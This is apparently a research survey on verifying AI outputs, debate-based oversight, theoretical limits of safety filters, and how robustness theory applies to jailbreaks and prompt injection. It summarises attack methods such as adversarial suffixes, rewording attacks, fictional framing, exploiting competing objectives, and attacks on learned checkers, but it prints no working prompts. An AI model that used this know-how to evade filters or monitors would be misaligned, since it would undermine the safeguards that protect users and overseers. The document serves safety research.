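Checking a factorization can be much easier than finding one. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The difference grows quickly as the primes get larger. Multiplying two 300-digit primes takes about 90,000 single-digit products, while no known method could recover them from their product on existing computers.

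The class NP contains problems whose answers can be easier to check than to produce. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes it as a system in which a powerful prover writes a short certificate and a much weaker verifier checks it. Only "yes" answers are guaranteed to have such a certificate. For example, nobody knows a type of short certificate that works for every logical formula that is unsatisfiable.

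### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured whether language models are better at judging answers than at producing them. A generator f writes many answers to each question, a verifier g scores them, and the procedure discards those with low scores. The verifier may be the same model as the generator. In this setting, the generation–verification gap is

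gap(f, g) = accuracy of the answers that g keeps − accuracy of all of f's answers.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and the verifier keeps 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier keeps 32 correct and 18 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 40% to 64%, a gap of 24 percentage points. Dividing this gain by the largest possible gain, 60 points, gives a relative gap of 0.4.

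Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. On two sets of mathematics problems, small models such as Llama-2 7B gained nothing from nearly all methods of checking their own answers. When the models reasoned in writing before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training computation. On trivia questions, every gap was below one percentage point, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either.

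Solving sudoku puzzles of arbitrary size is NP-hard, but checking a completed grid is easy. Yet on 4 × 4 puzzles, a model with 7 billion parameters (Qwen-2 7B) solved 2.1% and gained nothing from checking, while the 72-billion-parameter version solved 8.8% and gained another 17 percentage points. A small model can therefore fail to verify answers even when verification is easy in theory. In these experiments, using computation for checking did not make up for having fewer parameters, because mainly the larger models benefited from it.

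Song and colleagues also paired different generators with different verifiers. The gap was larger when the verifier was more capable, and smaller when the generator was more capable because its errors were harder to detect.

### Why more attempts do not fix a weak verifier

Suppose a model keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. If each answer is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability w, the accepted answer is right with probability

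pt / (pt + (1 − p)w).

The formula does not depend on the number of attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a similar finding for code, in which wrong programs that pass the tests limit the accuracy of resampling. The table shows the result for t = 90%.

| Model's accuracy p | Accuracy after checking if w = 5% | Accuracy after checking if w = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
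| 10% | 67% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 47% |

An attacker who makes the model less accurate can also make the accepted answers less accurate, even if the verifier is unaffected. The damage is much smaller if the verifier rarely accepts wrong answers.

### Combining weak verifiers

A group of imperfect verifiers can be much better than any one of them. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) used 33 open models to judge 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. They define the "generation–verification gap" as the share of questions for which the model produced a correct answer but the system failed to pick one. A large gap is therefore a bad sign, unlike in Song and colleagues' work, where it is a good one.

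Averaged over four tests, the model's first answer was right 68.4% of the time, and at least one of its 100 answers was right for 91.9% of questions. Taking the most common answer gave 72.2%. Weaver gave 87.7%, 4.2 points below the 91.9% that would come from picking a right answer whenever there was one.

Weaver gives more weight to more accurate verifiers, and it estimates their accuracy almost without labelled examples by looking at how often they agree. Suppose two verifiers have accuracies a and b on both right and wrong answers, and make their errors independently. Then

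2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

With three verifiers, there are three such equations and three unknowns. For example, if the pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time and each verifier is better than chance, the accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%.

The calculation goes wrong if verifiers share mistakes, because agreement on a mistake then counts as evidence of accuracy. An attacker would also look for these shared mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, which they attribute to correlated biases on hard questions. *FUSE* (2026) presents a method that uses no labels and is designed to account for this dependence.

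Splitting a check into smaller parts helps too. *FineVerify* (2026) checks a web-search agent's answers against evidence for each sub-question. Accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16, while accuracy with majority voting hardly improved. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports gains from finer scores, repeated evaluation and separate criteria. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses one component to propose errors in a solution and another to vote on whether they are real. The system could reject only a limited number of correct solutions. Within that limit, it caught more faulty ones as it examined smaller parts, but the improvement levelled off.

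All of these results are averages over ordinary test questions. They do not bound what an attacker could get past the verifiers.

### Models that prove their answers

Interactive proofs do provide such a bound. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. The protocol must be *complete*, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of every true claim, and *sound*, meaning that no prover, however powerful, can convince the verifier of a false claim with more than a small probability s.

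For example, a person who cannot tell red from green can test a prover's claim that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. The person hides the balls, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks the prover whether they have changed places. If the balls have the same colour, the prover can only guess, and has about a one in a million chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the person, even though they receive no certificate that someone else could read. *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts Shamir's 1992 theorem that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP.

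Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and prove that its answer was right. For 35 and 21, the answer is 7 and the proof is the pair of coefficients −1 and 2. The verifier checks that 7 divides both numbers and that −1 × 35 + 2 × 21 = 7. Any common divisor of 35 and 21 also divides this sum, so none is larger than 7. No coefficients can make a wrong answer pass, so s = 0 for this verifier.

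An ordinary version of the 6.3-million-parameter transformer answered correctly 99.8% of the time but gave no proofs. After training on examples of accepted proofs, it gave a correct answer with a valid proof for 60.3% of inputs. Further training that rewarded accepted proofs raised this to 78.3%. A model that learned to write some steps of Euclid's algorithm before the proof reached 96.0%. Writing these steps, a form of chain of thought, made more answers checkable, although the models were already almost always right.

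The share of answers that the model proves is an average over inputs, but soundness holds for every input. An attacker who chooses the input numbers can therefore make the model fail to prove its answer, but cannot make the verifier accept a wrong answer. The verifier needs no training and hardly any computation.

This guarantee requires a precise definition of the right answer and a hand-written verifier with a soundness proof. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier as well, so its reliability again depends on learning. A person could check the outputs instead, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes the verifier carries out every check exactly, and human reviewers make mistakes.

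### Debate

Debate uses a second model to help a human judge find errors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a version in which two models compete by taking turns making short statements about a question, and the judge decides which one gave the most true, useful information.

Irving and colleagues analysed an idealized version of debate in which the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm and the debaters play perfectly. A judge working alone can answer questions in P, and one that checks a single model's answer can answer questions in NP. If an opponent can reply once, the judge can answer questions in Σ₂ᴾ, and with polynomially many turns it can answer questions in PSPACE.

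Debate lets a judge check a count of the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ without testing all of the roughly 10³⁰ numbers. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, so Bob picks that half and Alice splits it again. After 100 rounds, they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for every problem debate can decide, the judge needs to consult only about log n points of the transcript, where n is the size of the problem.

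Debate depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this fails, which also came up in earlier experiments. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into sub-claims so hard that the opponent knows one must be false but can't find it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem, and the honest side wins more often even with limited computation. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that the debaters must then write out the whole argument in a form a person could judge.

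In their own protocol, Bob assigns a probability to each of Alice's sub-claims, and Alice has to find one that he got wrong. If neither can locate the flaw in a false argument, Bob wins. An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning it still holds when the probabilities of its sub-claims change slightly. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the earlier definition of stability. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice still holds only on average over questions.

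*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for each individual question. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching an error. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn her argument, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors.

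If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims at each of five levels, the bottom level has about 9.5 billion claims. Bob's chance of reaching an error in one attempt is at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, so he is very likely to find one within a few thousand attempts. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

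Real judges can be misled in ways these theorems do not cover. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate made people more accurate but had mixed effects on weaker AI judges. In one setting, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that even when a debate establishes the right fact, the way the evidence is presented can still mislead the judge.

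### Whether safety judgements have short certificates

To call a text harmless is to make a claim about every possible use of it. One harmful use, described in enough detail, is a certificate that the text is harmful, but no known short certificate of harmlessness works in general. Verifying that a network is robust also means checking a claim about all possible cases.

Debate seems suited to such claims. One model says that the text is harmless, the other names a harmful use, and a person judges whether that use is realistic and does harm. This works only if the second model can find a harmful use whenever one exists, which may take an infeasible search. The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues also covers only questions where both "yes" and "no" have proofs that can be checked in limited time with the help of human judgement. As far as anyone knows, such a proof exists only for the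 claim that a text is harmful.

The person must also recognize harm when it is pointed out. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that work on supervising stronger AI systems generally assumes that the question lies in the polynomial hierarchy, which consists of P, NP, Σ₂ᴾ and the similar classes above them. This assumes there is a definite rule for settling the final step. But whether advice does harm can depend on who follows it and what happens years later. Safety policies can also be ambiguous, and this ambiguity affects experiments with longer reasoning too.

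Narrower questions are easier to state as precise rules. For example, a checker can establish that a program stays within its memory limits or that a reply contains no customer's account number. A developer can use a sound verifier for these properties and leave the broader judgement to a learned checker.

### Attacks on a learned checker

A learned checker is itself a classifier, so the results on robust classification apply to it. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of requests and a checker misses 5% of harmful answers. If the two failures are independent, a harmful answer gets through on one request in 2,000. But an attacker searches for requests that cause failures, and needs only one on which both the model and the checker fail.

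Searching for answers that a checker rates highly can cause similar problems even without an attacker. Song and colleagues held knockout tournaments in which the checker was a model that compared pairs of answers. Each round generally improved accuracy less than the one before. They attribute this to a growing share of surviving answers that had won because of the checker's errors.

Under strong assumptions, a learned verifier can be guaranteed never to accept faulty reasoning, even from an attacker. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) considers a finite list of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. The learner discards every candidate that rejects a correct example in the training data. The learned verifier then accepts new reasoning only if all the remaining candidates accept it. These always include the perfect verifier, which rejects any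 faulty reasoning.

This safety requires rejecting some correct reasoning. To make such rejections rare, the paper's bound requires a number of examples proportional to the number of candidates, whereas in ordinary learning it would be proportional to the logarithm of that number. The bound is therefore useless when the list of candidates is very long.

### The undecidability argument

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter can perfectly enforce a rule about what an output means. It is easier to look for forbidden words than to decide what a text would enable someone to do. Their argument is clearest when the output is a program, because a program's meaning can be defined as its behaviour on every input.

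They rely on Rice's theorem. Take any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has that property. Glukhov and colleagues quote the theorem without proving it, but the standard proof is short:

1. Suppose a filter always decides correctly whether a program's behaviour is permitted. Assume that doing nothing is permitted, and let B be a program whose behaviour is forbidden.
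2. For any program M and input v, define a program Q that first runs M on v and then, if M ever finishes, does whatever B would do.
3. If M finishes, Q behaves like B, which is forbidden. If M runs forever, Q does nothing, which is permitted.
4. The filter's verdict on Q would therefore reveal whether M finishes on v. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program and input, so the filter cannot exist.

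If the policy forbids doing nothing, the same proof works with a permitted program in place of B.

### Three objections

The proof is correct, but Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to computers with limited memory and models with outputs of limited length, which are the conditions a real filter works under. A program with b bits of memory, including its input, can be in at most 2ᵇ states. After that many steps it has either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself forever. A filter could therefore decide the question by running the program for 2ᵇ steps, but with 1,000 bits of memory that can mean about 10³⁰¹ steps, which is impractical.

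A more important objection is that a filter may refuse any program it cannot show to be harmless. Rice's theorem rules out a filter that is right about every program, but it allows one that never passes a forbidden program and sometimes refuses a harmless one. A filter that refuses everything is a trivial example, and one that passes only programs on an approved list is more useful. A filter can also require a proof of good behaviour with each program and check the proof, as in the work of Amit and colleagues. The theorem implies that any such filter must refuse infinitely many harmless programs, because if it refused only finitely many, adding them as exceptions would give a perfect filter.

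Undecidability also concerns all programs, including ones that nobody would write, and the behaviour of many ordinary programs is easy to establish. An attacker has a reason to submit difficult cases, and Glukhov and colleagues point to malware detection, where malware writers try to make their programs hard to analyse. If the filter refuses difficult cases, the attacker gets nothing through, but the filter also refuses harmless requests that are hard to tell from harmful ones. The theorem gives no estimate of how many such requests there are.

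The argument is weaker still for ordinary prose, because an essay or a set of instructions has no formally defined behaviour to which Rice's theorem could apply.

### What remains with a time limit

Replacing "ever" with a time limit removes the dependence on infinite computation. Suppose the filter has to decide whether a program does something forbidden within T steps on one particular input. It can run the program for T steps and watch. The time hierarchy theorem shows, without any unproven assumption, that no method that takes much less time than T can be right about every program.

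Deciding whether *any* input leads to forbidden behaviour is harder. If inputs have 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ to try. A harmful input would be a certificate, so the question is in NP when T is polynomial in the length of the input, and it is also NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time filter can be right about every program. Requiring a short proof that a program is harmless does not entirely solve this, because unless NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt, some harmless programs have no such proof and the filter has to refuse them.

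The same reasoning extends to human judgement. One can replace "harmless in every use" with "harmless in every use that someone could describe and check within time T, with the help of human judgement". Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a class of problems with this form, coNTIME(T) with access to human judgement. The time limit makes the question precise and, if the judgements are consistent, decidable. But it leaves out harms that take longer than T to describe or check, and the number of uses to consider can still be exponential in T.

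Running the program under supervision is sometimes easier than predicting what it will do. If the operator controls the computer, a monitor can stop the program just before a forbidden action, such as deleting a protected file. The monitor only has to detect the action when it is about to happen. Monitoring doesn't help with text that a user takes away and uses elsewhere.

Filters can also fail because they can do less computation than the model they guard. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no filter that uses much less computation than the model can be fully reliable.

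A filter with too little computation for the hardest cases must either pass some harmful outputs or refuse some harmless ones. More computation can reduce both kinds of error, but we cannot predict from worst-case theorems how much it would reduce them on the requests people actually make.

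## Whether results about small perturbations apply to jailbreaks in natural language

A jailbreak is an input that leads a language model to break the rules its developer trained it to follow. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes the attack as replacing a prompt P, a request the model should refuse, with a modified prompt P′ that gets an on-topic answer to P. The paper's mild example of P is a question about which tools one needs to cut down a stop sign.

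This resembles the definition of an adversarial example, with P as the original input and P′ as the altered one. But most theorems about perturbations rely on assumptions that are natural for images and may not hold for text.

### How far a prompt may change

Researchers keep an altered image close to the original so that the correct label stays the same. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack, because the correct label changes too. There is no similar reason to keep an altered prompt P′ close to the original prompt P, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt was. An attacker may wrap the request in a story, spread it over several messages or add thousands of words.

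Taken literally, this means that the perturbation set U(x) contains every possible text for every x. A single successful jailbreak then counts against every input, so the robust error is either 0 or 1. A model that refuses everything scores 0. Even this broad definition needs exceptions. Rando and colleagues note that asking a model to repeat a harmful text reveals no meaningful vulnerability, because the attacker must already have the text.

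One could instead limit the number of tokens the attacker changes, but this count ignores meaning. Replacing "car" with "bomb" counts as one change, the same as replacing it with "automobile".

The worst case is also harder to find for language models than for small image classifiers. Marro and Lombardi found that fast attacks on small image classifiers come within a few per cent of the exact answer. For language models, Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do, so a low measured attack success rate may be weak evidence that the true robust error is low.

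### Labels, separation and known perturbation sets

Many of the theorems require that allowed changes preserve the correct label. A limit of one changed token doesn't guarantee this. It allows changing "my" to "her" in "How do I get into my car without a key?", which can change the right response, but forbids translating the question into French, which does not.

The same example shows that harmful and harmless requests are not well separated under this distance. If two prompts with opposite labels differ in one token, no classifier can be robust to one-token changes on both. If a car owner and a thief type identical words, the distance is zero and the text alone does not determine the label.

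A more natural perturbation set contains every prompt that makes the same request. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) formalize a version of this. They split each prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query, and the concept alone determines which answers are relevant, so the label is constant across the perturbation set by definition. Su and colleagues acknowledge that whether a concept is harmful can depend on culture, law and social norms.

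The distribution-free learning bounds hold for any perturbation set, so they would apply to the set of all ways of making a request. But Hanneke and Shaeiri assume that the learner knows the set, and nobody can list everything in this one. A developer who trains against a list of known attacks can get a guarantee only for that list. The bounds also assume that the original inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, whereas a jailbreaker chooses the request as well as its wording.

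### Concentration without coordinates

The law of robustness depends on isoperimetry, and Peter points out that the definition of isoperimetry uses only the distance between points. The law therefore extends beyond Euclidean space to any space with a distance and a probability distribution. That distance defines the Lipschitz constant, and an effective dimension replaces the number of coordinates d. Results that rely on Euclidean geometry, such as Peter's own for log-concave distributions, do not extend to other spaces.

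The law could therefore apply to text if someone showed that text is concentrated in this sense. Random text is concentrated in this way. Suppose a text consists of k independent tokens, and the distance between two texts is the share of positions at which they differ. By McDiarmid's inequality, a function with Lipschitz constant 1 differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2kt²), so the effective dimension is of order k. For 1,000 tokens, the probability of a deviation of 0.1 or more is at most about four in a billion.

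Real tokens depend on one another, and texts form clusters. For example, in a collection that is half English and half French, the share of English words is close to 0 or 1 in nearly every text. Bubeck and Sellke's version of the law for mixtures can handle two languages if the texts in each are concentrated, but text also clusters by topic, author and format, which may produce too many clusters for that version to apply.

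Smoothness is another problem. *The Price of Robustness* notes that self-attention is not Lipschitz in general, because its output can change arbitrarily fast when the input vectors are large. A language model with a fixed vocabulary has only finitely many possible input vectors, so its slope on real inputs is bounded, but the bound may be very large.

The paper suggests that its law for classifiers suits transformers better because it measures the distance to the decision boundary instead of the slope. That law still assumes isoperimetry, and its stronger form also requires an input space without gaps, whereas separate texts have gaps between them. The weaker form implies that a model needs on the order of n√d parameters, instead of nd, for a fixed level of fit and stability.

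### Results that never needed a norm

Degwekar and colleagues used tasks on bit strings to show that robustness can require slow computation. A text file is also a bit string, so their theorems already cover some tasks on text, although not necessarily any that people care about. But the attacker in their theorems can flip only a limited number of bits, whereas a jailbreaker can rewrite the entire prompt.

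Other results let the attacker submit any input. They include Goldwasser and colleagues' result on a learner that may abstain, Głuch and colleagues' analysis of games, and the undecidability argument about filters. The limits on what a transformer can compute without a chain of thought also apply to natural language, because they concern functions on strings and involve no attacker.

### A theory of adversarial suffixes

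Some researchers have developed theories specifically for prompts. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) study attacks that append a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request. They ask how long the suffixes in adversarial training must be to protect against longer ones.

Their theorem concerns a linear transformer, which here has a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear function. Its prompt contains N solved examples of a regression task, each consisting of an input xᵢ and the answer w·xᵢ, followed by a new input. The attacker appends M further examples and may shift each of their inputs by a limited distance. If the model trains against M_train such examples and then faces M_test, its squared error is at most of order

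d + d²/N + N² · M_test² / M_train⁴.

The last term comes from squaring the effect of the altered examples on the model. The model averages over its examples, so M_test altered ones have an effect proportional to M_test/N times the model's weights. Training against altered examples reduces those weights to a size roughly proportional to (N/M_train)². If the test suffix is four times as long, the training suffixes therefore need to be only twice as long.

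A serious weakness of the bound, however, is that its exact form is always more than four times the error of a model that ignores the prompt and answers 0. Smaller weights protect the model partly by making it ignore its examples, so a low bound does not show that the model still does its task.

Fu and colleagues trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens found by automated search, then attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. When the attacker used the same search method, success rates in all five models rose with √M_test/M_train, where M_test and M_train are the suffix lengths in the attack and in training, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced attack success by at least 30%, even for suffixes of 120 tokens.

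Training on suffixes gave uneven protection against attacks that don't use them. PAIR, which uses a second language model to reword the request, succeeded against the model Vicuna-7B 84% of the time before this training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes and 55% after training on 50-token suffixes. The success rate of an attack that sets the request in nested fictional scenes fell from 76% to zero. Suffix length is a useful measure of attacks that add a suffix, but it does not predict how well a model will resist rewording.

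### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

A language model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. Searching for harmful prompts during training is slow, so some researchers instead shift these vectors slightly, using the model's gradients to find damaging changes quickly. It is not obvious why training on shifted vectors should protect against changes to the words themselves.

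Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation for a linear transformer with an embedding matrix. They prove an upper bound on its error when an attacker alters the inputs before the embedding step. Part of the bound is proportional to

1 / (s⁴ + ε⁴),

where ε is the size of the shifts in training and s is the smallest singular value of the embedding matrix, a measure of how little it can stretch an input. Larger shifts in training therefore lower this part. The rest of the bound is a constant that does not shrink.

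In experiments on six language models, the method also worked against rewording. The success rate of PAIR, an attack that rewords requests, fell from 64.4% to 7.8% against Vicuna-7B. The perturbation set used in training does not explain this protection, because a reworded request usually has a different number of tokens and so is not a small shift of the original embeddings.

Part of the explanation may be that the models became less useful. The share of Vicuna's answers that a judge preferred to those of an older reference model fell from 77% to 37%, and Mistral-7B's share fell from 91% to 16%. Fu and Wang also tried a version that makes the singular values more equal. It raised Vicuna's share to 65%, with PAIR succeeding against Vicuna 16% of the time, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's share from 46% to 30%.

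### A claim that larger models are safer

A theorem in Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, bears directly on whether robustness requires parameters. It also concerns linear transformers that solve regression tasks from N examples. The attacker may change the distribution of tasks by a distance of up to ρ, roughly the average distance by which the tasks must move to turn one distribution into the other. The extra error is at most

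C · ρ · √(d/m) + ρ² / (2√N),

plus a term of order 1/N, where m is the width of an attention head. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tolerable ρ grows in proportion to √m.

The proof does not establish this. The factor √(d/m) is supposed to come from a lemma about the model's sensitivity, but the lemma's bound does not contain m, and the factor enters as a scaling assumption. The second term also does not shrink as m grows. If the tolerable extra error is 0.1 and N = 16, the bound guarantees nothing beyond ρ = 0.89, however large the model is. An upper bound on the error of large models also could not show that small models must fail.

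Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters by flipping the labels of some examples in the prompt. They recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, this share was 44%, 51% and 59% for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. With four examples, the 3-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the one with 7 billion, 60% against 57%. These figures are hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues also state that they flipped at most half of the labels.

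Across all the models, this measure of robustness had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on unaltered prompts. Part of this correlation follows from how the measure is defined, since a model whose accuracy on unaltered prompts is below 70% has no tolerance. False examples in a prompt are also a different problem from requests for forbidden information.

### Limiting the attacker by the output

Su and colleagues measure how far an attack moves the model's output, so they don't need to define a distance between texts. For a given harmful concept, suppose there are n possible answers, some harmful and some safe. The model assigns a probability to each, and a query counts as a jailbreak if the total probability of the harmful answers is at least p. With p = 1%, the attacker gets a harmful answer about once in 100 attempts.

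The attacker may choose among queries that shift the output distribution by at most ε. Su and colleagues prove that a jailbreak exists with probability at least

1 − γ · (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and a grows with the share of answers that are harmful. The factor γ measures how strongly training favours output distributions beyond the attacker's reach, compared with picking distributions uniformly at random. The proof again uses high-dimensional geometry. If the harmful share is large enough, nearly all output distributions are close to one that counts as a jailbreak.

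The theorem's name, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", overstates its result. The theorem assumes that rewording can move the output by ε towards harmful answers. At p = 1%, moving one percentage point of probability is always enough for a jailbreak, so for large ε the conclusion is almost the same as the assumption. For small ε, the result depends heavily on γ, which safety training is meant to increase. Confining the outputs to a half-sized copy of the space of distributions makes the density there 2^(n−1) times the uniform density, and a γ of that size can make the bound negative.

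Su and colleagues also proposed a change to safety training. Standard methods penalize a model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, even on harmful prompts, where the earlier version may give harmful answers. Su and colleagues instead compared the model with the earlier version's response to a prompt that included a reminder about ethical standards. On one benchmark, the average success rate across direct requests and ten kinds of attack fell from 42.0% to 37.0%. This is a modest practical gain, but it does not test the theorem.

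### Adversarial examples or failures to apply a rule

Fu and Wang describe jailbreak prompts as adversarial examples that produce unsafe behaviour. On this view, text is another input space, and the main task is to find the right perturbation set. Adversarial training provides some support for this view, since it works against adversarial suffixes and sometimes protects against very different kinds of attack.

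Wei and colleagues stress the differences. A jailbreak draws out something that the model is able to do, whereas an ordinary adversarial example causes a mistake. People can usually understand how a jailbreak works, and the same one can serve for many requests. Wei and colleagues propose two explanations, neither of which involves distance:

- *Competing objectives.* Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. One attack added a harmless-looking instruction that made refusal unlikely. When the researchers changed it to ask for a neutral greeting, GPT-4 no longer gave the forbidden answers.
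- *Mismatched generalization.* A model learns language from far more varied text than its safety training covers. It may understand a request in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

Attacks based on these ideas succeeded against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of 2023, on all 32 harmful prompts taken from the developers' tests. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment (2026)* reports further evidence for mismatched generalization from attacks that combine several techniques. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models (2025)* extends the two explanations by comparing the kinds of text that each stage of training covers.

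Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not by itself solve conflicts between objectives or mismatched generalization. The conflicts come from what developers train the model to do, not from a lack of capacity. A larger model may be more exposed to mismatched generalization, because it understands more kinds of text that its safety training never included. They conclude that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

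Perturbation theory fits jailbreaks that put a harmful request in an unfamiliar form better than those that exploit competing objectives. A model that fails to recognize the unfamiliar form responds differently to two versions of the same request, which is a robust error if the perturbation set is defined by meaning. A model with competing objectives may recognize the request as harmful and answer anyway. Making its judgement of harm more stable would not help, because it also needs a rule about which objective takes priority. In either case, a model that reasons before answering could restate the request in plain words and check it against its rules, which would take more computation but no more parameters.

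## What experiments with longer reasoning say about the theory

The theories differ on when longer reasoning should make a model more robust. If the robust rule takes more computation than a fragile shortcut, reasoning should help as long as the attacker doesn't change the facts the rule needs. If the obstacle is a lack of sequential steps, the benefit should grow with the number of steps that depend on one another. If answers are easier to check than to produce, the benefit should be largest where the model can check a draft. No theory predicts a benefit where the rule doesn't determine which response is right.

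### Clear rules and ambiguous ones

In their January 2025 tests of o1-preview and o1-mini, Zaremba and colleagues changed nothing about the models except how much reasoning they requested. In one group of tasks, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus 1, or the right answer times 7. The researchers also varied the attacker's effort by filling the block with more examples of the wrong behaviour, letting an attacking model revise its text up to 25 times, or running a longer gradient search over the model's input vectors.

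The success rate of attacks using a block of examples tended to zero as reasoning grew, regardless of the number of examples. Commands hidden in web pages also stopped working in most settings. Longer reasoning helped against the gradient search in nearly all tasks, but an attacker who could set several input vectors to any value soon succeeded almost every time.

In these tasks, as in the example with a hint and a list of permutations, the attacker can add a false cue but cannot change the problem itself. In that respect, the tasks fit the theory that robust rules require more computation. However, they are not evidence that the model lacked sequential steps, since even a shallow circuit can add two numbers.

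The "times 7" attack failed when the model reasoned very little, worked more often when it reasoned somewhat more, and failed again when it reasoned a lot. Zaremba and colleagues believe that with very little reasoning, the model had too little computation to carry out the attacker's instruction. Extra computation can therefore help either the attacker or the defender until the model works out which instruction has priority.

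More reasoning made little difference when an attacking model could freely rewrite requests for harmful information. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning level. It typically removed any sign of bad intent early on, after which a helpful answer might not break the rules. In such cases the rewriting had changed the correct label, and more computation cannot recover the original label from text that no longer determines it. Against 35 known jailbreaks applied to 60 clearly forbidden requests, however, robustness rose almost steadily with more reasoning. The ambiguity of the rule therefore seems to matter more than the harmful subject.

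Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing its reasoning level. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five levels, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. The number of attempts needed roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest, but attacks still succeeded. The paper numbers the levels from 1 to 5 without giving the computation used at each, so the result does not show how fast a defender's computation must grow to keep up with attackers.

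Longer reasoning was not always safer. At all but the lowest requested level of reasoning, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of inputs with the longest reasoning than on inputs with reasoning of typical length. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes got stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker could try to provoke. An attacker could also get the model to reason less, and o1-mini was more vulnerable to this than o1-preview.

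In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found the same split in 12 open models, most with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the reasoning length at values from 100 to 16,000 tokens, cutting the reasoning off at the limit or adding the word "Wait" if the model tried to stop early. Over that range, QwQ-32B's rate of ignoring injected instructions rose from about 35% to 75%, and its rate of resisting attempts to extract a secret key rose from about 60% to 80%. On directly harmful requests, Qwen3-8B's robustness stayed at about 70% whatever the length.

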